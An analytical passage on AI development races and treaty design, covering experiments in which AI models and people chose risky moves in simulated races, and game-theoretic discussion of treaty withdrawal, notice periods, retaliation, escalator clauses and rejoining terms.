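In two-player races, seven AI models varied widely in how often they chose the Unsafe option. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, and Google's Gemini models between 73% and 83%. People chose it 56% of the time. The models also reacted to different things. A rival's last move best predicted what people did, but GPT-5-nano's choices followed its position in the race more closely.

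Neither people nor AI models behaved as the theory predicted. A simplified evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population, predicted that players would choose Unsafe about 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. People's behaviour barely changed between 60% and 90%, and GPT-5-nano's barely changed across all three levels.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using two small OpenAI models. These are the only results from either experiment on races with more than two players.

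| Model | Unsafe choices with 3 players | With 4 players | With 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model played steadily more recklessly as players were added. But Pham and colleagues ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and none with two players under the same conditions. They also used Han and colleagues' payoff formula, under which careful players earn less as the group grows. The results therefore can't show the effect of an extra competitor by itself.

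GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was last. The pattern reversed when its instructions described its company's executive as willing to take large risks, with the model playing Unsafe 63% of the time as a leader and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this was because Unsafe moves are faster, so the players who took the most risks had become the leaders. The same problem affects simple comparisons in the human experiment, where winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

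Instructions affected the models' choices more than position did. Telling a model that its executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised its Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models may not have understood the game well. When Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

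### Whether a leader would use its lead for safety

If a close race leaves no time for precautions, one state well ahead of its rivals might be safer than several that are level. This is an argument for helping one careful state win, but it holds only if that state would know it was ahead and would choose to slow down.

The American project to build the atomic bomb is a discouraging example. Some of its physicists, including Edward Teller, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Teller privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The team found that this was very unlikely, but some members kept worrying until after the first test. Emery and colleagues attribute the government's haste partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. They also cite the observation of Daniel Ellsberg, who later worked on American nuclear war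 planning, that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

A leader in AI might hurry for similar reasons. It could mistake a weak rival for a strong one, think the danger is small, or want a bigger lead to secure its dominance. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model does none of these things, because it gains nothing from winning by more than it needs to.

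A close race does not always rule out caution. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 despite having close competitors. But two weeks is a small part of even a seven-month lead, and a government might be less willing to wait if it thought its independence was at stake.

Safety may depend on the trailing state's choices as well as the leader's. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *International Races for Risky Technologies*, model two states racing to deploy a technology that endangers both. According to Emery and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the model, a wide gap between the states made disaster less likely when enmity was low but more likely when it was high. A state that is far behind and dreads losing the race has little to lose by taking greater risks.

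Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, so a team that is far enough behind has nothing to gain by cutting safety. If luck can decide the race, a desperate follower might occasionally win with a very unsafe AI. A wide lead would then make the leader safer and the follower more dangerous, and the overall effect on safety would depend on how likely the follower was to win.

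### The case for getting through the race quickly

In *Racing toward clarity*, an essay in a 2025 RAND collection, political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between states more stable. States may be in most danger while they don't know who will build AGI or what it will be able to do, and faster development would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies that unrestrained competition invites disaster.

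Racing could shorten the dangerous period, but this helps only if haste does not make each month much more dangerous. Suppose that at a slow pace the period lasts 24 months, with a 1% risk of catastrophe in each. The total risk is about 21%. If racing halves the period but raises the monthly risk to 2%, the total stays about the same. At 3% a month, it rises to 31%. Nobody has measured the length of the period or the monthly risk, but models of racing give reasons to expect the monthly risk to rise when rivals are close.

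*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that haste would raise the risk of war as well as the risk of losing control of AI. (Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*.) AI capability is harder to measure than a missile stockpile, so two governments could each believe they were stronger and enter a war expecting to win. A state that was falling behind might let an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons so that it could respond faster. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions.

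Rendall and colleagues report that other analysts worry AI could help one state find another's submarines and mobile missiles, which would weaken the second state's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. Even if he is right, a government that believed its deterrent was at risk might be quicker to use nuclear weapons in a crisis.

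The uncertainty that worries Kreps might not end with AGI either. Rendall and colleagues think superintelligence may soon follow AGI. Two states that reached AGI within a few months of each other would then have to guess which was improving faster.

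## Treaty terms and responses meant to stop withdrawals from spreading

The members of an AI treaty could try to deter the first withdrawal by threatening to all race if one state leaves to race. A government that hoped to gain a lead by leaving would then have to expect several rivals working at full speed. But if it left anyway, the remaining members would have to either start the race that the treaty was meant to prevent or show other governments considering withdrawal that the threat was empty.

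### Permanent and limited retaliation

Game theorists study such threats with repeated games, in which players face the same choice each round and can respond to what others did earlier. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each state gets 3 per round if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Suppose each round lasts six months, and a government values a payoff one round away at 90% of the same payoff today. If both states stay in the treaty for good, that government values its payoffs at 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 30.

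A state that leaves gets 4 in the first round, before its rival reacts. If the rival retaliates permanently, both states get 2 in every later round, and leaving is worth only 22 in total. If the rival retaliates for a fixed number of rounds, both states race for those rounds and then return to the treaty.

| How long the rival races in response | Value of leaving (staying is worth 30) | Value to the rival once it starts retaliating | Chance of an outright win above which leaving pays |
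|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 30.1 | 29 | Any |
| 2 rounds | 29.3 | 28.1 | 2% |
| 5 rounds | 27.3 | 25.9 | 7% |
| 10 rounds | 25.1 | 23.5 | 13% |
| Permanently | 22 | 20 | 19% |

In this example, one round of retaliation is too little to deter a state, and two rounds are just enough. Deterring a more impatient government, perhaps one facing an election, would take longer retaliation. Three rounds would be needed to deter a government that valued the next round at only 55% of the present one, and even permanent retaliation would not deter one that valued it at less than 50%.

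The last column is calculated without the assumption that there will always be a next round. Suppose that a state racing alone for six months has some chance of winning outright, and that winning is worth 60, twice as much as permanent restraint. A threat to race for two rounds then fails to deter it once that chance exceeds 2%, and a threat to race permanently fails once it exceeds 19%. A government that believed it could win quickly and decisively would therefore be hard to deter with any threat to race.

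A threat of permanent retaliation is also harder to believe. Once one state has left, a permanent race is worth 20 to its rival and a two-round race is worth 28.1, so both states would gain by calling off the permanent race and negotiating. A government planning to leave could expect this and discount the threat.

Mistakes are another reason to keep retaliation short. If there were a 5% chance in each round that a member wrongly concluded its rival was racing, permanent retaliation would end the treaty after ten years on average. If retaliation were limited to two rounds, the treaty would survive, though the states would spend about 9% of their time racing by mistake.

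All this assumes a prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game, a state that trusts its rival loses by leaving even if nobody retaliates, since its payoff is 3 instead of 5. A threat to race would then add little deterrence, and it might reduce the other members' trust in the state that made it.

International law also limits how states may retaliate when another state breaks a treaty. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) explains that a cycle of breach and counter-breach could otherwise quickly destroy cooperation. The paper distinguishes breaking a treaty from leaving it. A state that leaves with proper notice has done nothing unlawful, so members that want to punish withdrawal should write the penalty into the treaty.

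### Two proposals for the terms of exit

Scher and colleagues warn that if one country leaves the treaty to race towards superintelligence, others might follow, and they conclude that the treaty needs barriers to leaving. Under their draft, a withdrawing state would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year, it would have to move its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad approved by the treaty's governing council, or make them permanently unusable. Inspectors would certify that the state could no longer train a forbidden system.

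A state that had left would also still be subject to what the draft calls protective actions. Members should normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its AI project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. This would close a loophole that states have used before. Helfer recounts that Germany, Italy and Japan left the League of Nations in the years before the Second World War and so avoided even its mild sanctions.

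If a departing state gave up its chips as the rule requires, its neighbours would have little reason to follow it out, because it couldn't race without them. But a government that wanted to race would probably expel the inspectors and keep its chips. The rule might therefore be most useful for showing why a state is leaving. Giving up the chips would show that the state had some other reason, such as intrusive inspections, while refusing would reveal that it intended to race, up to a year before it was legally free to do so. A member unsure whether to follow could then stay in the treaty if the exit was harmless and respond early if it was dangerous.

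Enforcement would be the weak point. Scher and colleagues cite as military precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, the 2025 air strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither country had nuclear weapons. Bombing American or Chinese data centres would be far more dangerous, so a threat to do it would be less believable. The draft treaty has members promise not to treat protective actions as provocations, but a state that had left would no longer be bound by it.

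Finke designs his exit clause for a different danger, that an outsider suddenly obtains enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of the outsider, so he sets the notice period at four months, the shortest time in which anyone had built a frontier data centre.

Suppose the outsider needs four months to build a data centre and the members notice after two. With Finke's notice period, the members would be free of the treaty two months after the data centre was ready. With 12 months' notice, they would be bound for ten months after it was ready, and might break the treaty instead. Finke adds that the right period would change if builders became faster, or if members could reliably monitor or prevent an outsider's build-up. Scher and colleagues can accept a longer wait partly because they rely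 on such monitoring and prevention.

His proposal does much less to slow an exit by a member that already has its chips. That member could restart on the day its notice ended, and a four-month notice period would leave little time to change its mind.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over exits from the Anti-Ballistic Missile and Non-Proliferation treaties. The naval treaty is an odd precedent, because it let any party end it, though not before the end of 1936. Its record better supports a fixed period in which nobody may leave than a treaty with no exit.

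Removing the withdrawal clause could also backfire. Helfer argues that states are more willing to join a treaty and accept deeper commitments if they can leave easily, though making exit harder discourages them from leaving whenever it suits them. If leaving is too hard, states may never agree to the treaty, or may violate it when its burdens grow unexpectedly. A government that could not openly leave an AI treaty might train models in secret, and its rivals would lose the warning that a notice period provides.

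Finke also wants the agreement to last five years, after which the members would adopt rules for relaxing it, extend it by two years or let it end. A fixed end date weakens any threat of retaliation, because others have little time left to punish a state that cheats near the end. Finke himself notes that developers who expected the members not to renew the limits could spend the final years preparing for a rapid restart.

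### How the two notice periods compare with those in other treaties

Finke's proposed notice period of four months is fairly short. He puts it at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements from *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010). When a treaty allows withdrawal but sets no notice period, the legal default is twelve months, but more than half of the agreements in a later sample of Koremenos's depart from that default, according to *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016).

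| Agreement | Notice required | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | |
| Outer Space Treaty | 12 months | |
| Paris Agreement | 12 months | No notice in the first three years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | A state at war stays bound until the war ends |
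| Scher and colleagues' draft | 12 months | Chips removed or disabled first |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | No exit before the end of 1936 |

Two of the main arms control treaties have shorter notice periods than either AI proposal. But they are a questionable model for an AI treaty, because a state can do much more in three months with idle AI chips than with a plan for a new missile.

States tend to choose longer notice periods when members are tempted to benefit from others' restraint without practising it themselves. Helfer's *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019) cites this as a finding of Koremenos's later research, and it also appeared in her work with Nau. A compute cap would create a strong temptation of this kind.

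A long notice period might not deter states from joining. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) found that, among environmental treaties between 2004 and 2014, states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods. A government may accept a longer wait to leave if its partners can't leave suddenly. But few of the treaties had long notice periods, and a delay in leaving an environmental treaty rarely puts a country's security at risk.

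States also preferred the kinds of withdrawal clause they had already accepted in other treaties. They might therefore prefer the familiar "extraordinary events" wording to a duty to give up chips. Scher and colleagues concede that such a duty goes beyond anything they readily found in older treaties.

### Whether notice gives time to negotiate or to prepare

A state can usually cancel its notice at any time before it takes effect. The United States cancelled its notice to leave the Universal Postal Union, and North Korea suspended its first notice to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Helfer records that South Africa and the Gambia also took back notices to leave the International Criminal Court. Those two reversals had little to do with other members. A South African court had ruled that the government needed parliament's approval to leave, and the Gambia had a new president.

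An election also undid the first American exit from the Paris climate agreement. President Trump announced the exit in June 2017, but the agreement's three-year bar on withdrawal and its notice period delayed it until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. The United States rejoined under his successor after only 107 days, and no other member left. A long wait can therefore outlast the government that wanted to leave, although no country gained a decisive advantage by being outside the Paris Agreement for a few months.

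Helfer says a state can use the notice period to threaten to leave and demand better terms. He expects such threats to work where all the members prefer some agreement to none, as with rules for air traffic control, and to work best for powerful states. In an AI treaty that resembled an assurance game, the members might agree to easier inspections and keep the treaty. In a prisoner's dilemma, the state that gave notice would want the others to hold back while it raced, and there might be no terms that satisfied everyone. Concessions would also be risky, because other members could learn that giving notice wins better terms.

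Japan is the clearest case of a state using its notice period to prepare: its designers worked on oversized battleships during the two years. What a state may do during the notice period therefore matters at least as much as how long the period lasts. If an AI treaty only capped training, every member could legally spend the 12 months preparing. No state would gain a long head start, but all of them would begin the race better equipped. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a departing state that complied would spend the year dismantling its equipment under inspection.

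A longer notice period would slow a cascade only if members waited for the previous state to leave before giving notice themselves. If five states left in turn, each giving notice on the day the previous one left, the last would leave 20 months after the first notice with a four-month notice period, and five years after it with a 12-month period. If each instead gave notice a week after the previous state did, the last would leave four weeks after the first, however long the notice period was.

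A member that took six weeks to decide whether to follow a rival out of the treaty would stay bound six weeks longer than the rival, so it might give notice at once as a precaution against starting late. A treaty could remove that pressure by letting any member that gave notice after the first state leave on the same day as that state. The Washington Naval Treaty had a cruder version of this rule, since one party's notice ended the treaty for all of them. If the other members were allowed but not required to leave on that day, a hesitant member could wait until near the deadline to decide. The rule could fail if every member waited until the last week and they all panicked at once.

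### Suspending obligations towards the departing state

Members could also respond to an exit without leaving the treaty themselves. Their measures would have to make staying less dangerous for a government whose rival may be racing. In the assurance game described earlier, such a government does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is below two-thirds. If a measure raised the payoff for holding back against a racing rival from 0 to 0.5, that threshold would rise to 80%. If it raised the payoff to 1, the government would never do better by racing.

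Some members may also be more loyal than their payoffs suggest. Helfer describes a 1984 experiment in which people playing a prisoner's dilemma could leave the game for a fixed payment. Uncooperative players left more often than cooperative ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite because cooperative players were earning less. But players who left were no longer affected by what the others did, while a state outside an AI treaty would still be exposed to everyone else's AI.

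The mildest measure would be to suspend obligations towards the state that left and keep the treaty in force among the rest. NATO members did this to Russia in 2011 under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. International law gives limited support for doing so after a lawful exit, because the Vienna Convention lets members suspend a treaty towards a state that has seriously breached it, and withdrawing with proper notice is not a breach. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) also describes a presumption against leaving only part of a treaty. An AI treaty would need a clause that allowed partial suspension.

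Partial suspension suits obligations that a member can owe to one state at a time, such as sharing inspection reports or selling chips. It doesn't suit the cap itself, because a model that China trained in response to an American withdrawal would be just as powerful in China's dealings with India or Japan.

Helfer distinguishes between trade agreements, whose benefits a state loses by leaving, and agreements that protect the global environment, which still give a departing state cleaner air. An AI treaty that only limited training would be like the environmental kind, because a state that left would still benefit from everyone else's restraint. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting members with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The remaining members could then withdraw that access from a state that left, without having to train any AI systems themselves.

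Suspension would probably raise a hesitant member's threshold for leaving only a little. It would give governments a response other than racing and stop the departing state from learning more about its rivals. Losing access to chips could keep a middle power in the treaty, but it would matter much less to the United States, which designs most of them, and perhaps little to China once its own industry was strong enough. Suspension might also come too late, because the draft gives the United States and China everything the treaty's technical body learns. Unless members changed that rule, either country could keep reading inspection reports throughout the year between giving notice and leaving.

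### Raising the cap for everyone

The members could instead agree in advance that if a capable state leaves, the cap rises by a set amount for all who remain. The London Naval Treaty of 1936, between the United States, Britain and France, had such a mechanism, which historians call the escalator clause. The treaty limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any other signatory of the earlier Washington Treaty refused to accept it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the United States gave its new battleships 16-inch guns. Britain kept the 14-inch guns it had already ordered.

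The members could also exceed the tonnage limit if a country outside the treaty did. Early in 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building ships of more than 35,000 tons, and Japan refused to say. They invoked this clause in March and agreed in June on a new limit of 45,000 tons, far below the 64,000 tons of Japan's *Yamato*.

The clause let the three governments respond to Japan without abandoning limits on one another, and they kept to the treaty until war began in 1939. This is only weak evidence in the clause's favour, because the three were not preparing to fight each other, and the remaining members of an AI treaty might trust one another much less. The clause also failed to match what Japan was building, because Japan kept its ship secret and the members had to guess about it.

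A preset increase would probably raise a hesitant member's threshold for leaving more than suspension would. The member could legally train better models, would fall behind more slowly, and would still have inspectors watching the other members. Finke already expects a treaty's limit to rise in steps as AI becomes safer, so members might already have procedures for raising it. But a preset increase would raise the limit because a state had become more dangerous, and each step would make the permitted models more dangerous too.

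A small increase in the limit might not be enough. Colossus 2 could exceed Scher and colleagues' limit a thousandfold within weeks, so a tenfold increase would leave the members far behind a state that raced in earnest. If the limit rose a thousandfold, the treaty would restrict very little. A preset increase seems most useful against an outsider with few chips or a former member moving cautiously.

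Setting the size of a cap increase in advance would also prevent a slow argument during a withdrawal. In the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, the technical body can change the training thresholds, but the governing council, whose first members would be the United States and China, can veto the change. If one of them gave notice, it might still have a seat during the notice period and could block an increase that would help its rivals. An automatic increase would avoid that veto, but it would give a member that wanted a higher cap a reason to exaggerate evidence that somebody was racing.

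### Keeping chips where others can reach them

Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to withdrawal that their draft omits. One is to place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. The owner would then lose the chips it needed to race, so a hesitant member would have much less to fear from the owner's exit. Of all these measures, this one would most raise the hesitant member's threshold for leaving, if it believed the host country would act.

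Finding such a host would be hard. Neither the United States nor China would trust a close partner of the other to hold its chips, and a small neutral country might give in to threats from either. The host could also use the chips itself or sell access to them. A state with its own chip factories could start building a second stock at home, though a large one would take many months.

Another option is to install switches in both countries' data centres that would let either government permanently shut down the other's chips. A state could then retaliate against a withdrawal without racing. But a state planning to leave would have a strong reason to use its switch first, and the other might do the same at any sign of trouble. If that sign turned out to be a false alarm, the shutdown could not be reversed.

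Chips that need regular approval from several governments to keep working would be safer in this respect. The other governments could stop a departing state's chips by refusing to renew its licence, and restore them if it rejoined. Scher and colleagues would require the locks in newly made chips, so older chips might keep working without approval. Aarne and Petrie found that enforcement through chips favours a state with a secret way around the locks, and this scheme would have the same weakness.

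### Terms for coming back

Limited retaliation works only if states can return to the treaty, so the treaty should say how. International organisations have often let states return on generous terms. Helfer gives examples of states that left organisations whose rules did not mention withdrawal, such as Indonesia, which left the United Nations in 1965. These states returned within a few years, accepted that they had only stopped taking part for a time, and often paid some of the dues they had missed.

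A clear procedure for rejoining the treaty could make a hesitant member more willing to wait after a rival leaves. If it thought the rival might return within a year, waiting would look better than joining a race that might soon end. But the same procedure would make leaving less risky for every member, including the hesitant one. In the repeated game above, a state that could leave for one round, race for one more and then return came out slightly ahead.

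States have also left treaties so they could rejoin on better terms. Helfer mentions Caribbean countries that withdrew from a human rights treaty and then tried to ratify it again with an exception for the death penalty. A government might leave an AI treaty over its inspections and offer to return if inspectors stayed away from its military sites. The treaty could require every returning state to accept the full original terms, although the other members might still make an exception to get a major power back.

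If a state that had withdrawn wanted to return, the hardest question would be what to do with the models it had trained outside the treaty. If it kept them, leaving would have given it a lasting lead, and the others would want to match it before they disarmed. Making it share them would spread the dangerous systems the treaty was meant to prevent. Deletion would be better, but inspectors could not easily confirm it, because a copy of even a very large model fits on a few hard drives. A return agreement would therefore probably have to rely on controlling the chips needed to run and improve such a model, and the other members would have to accept some risk that a copy survived.
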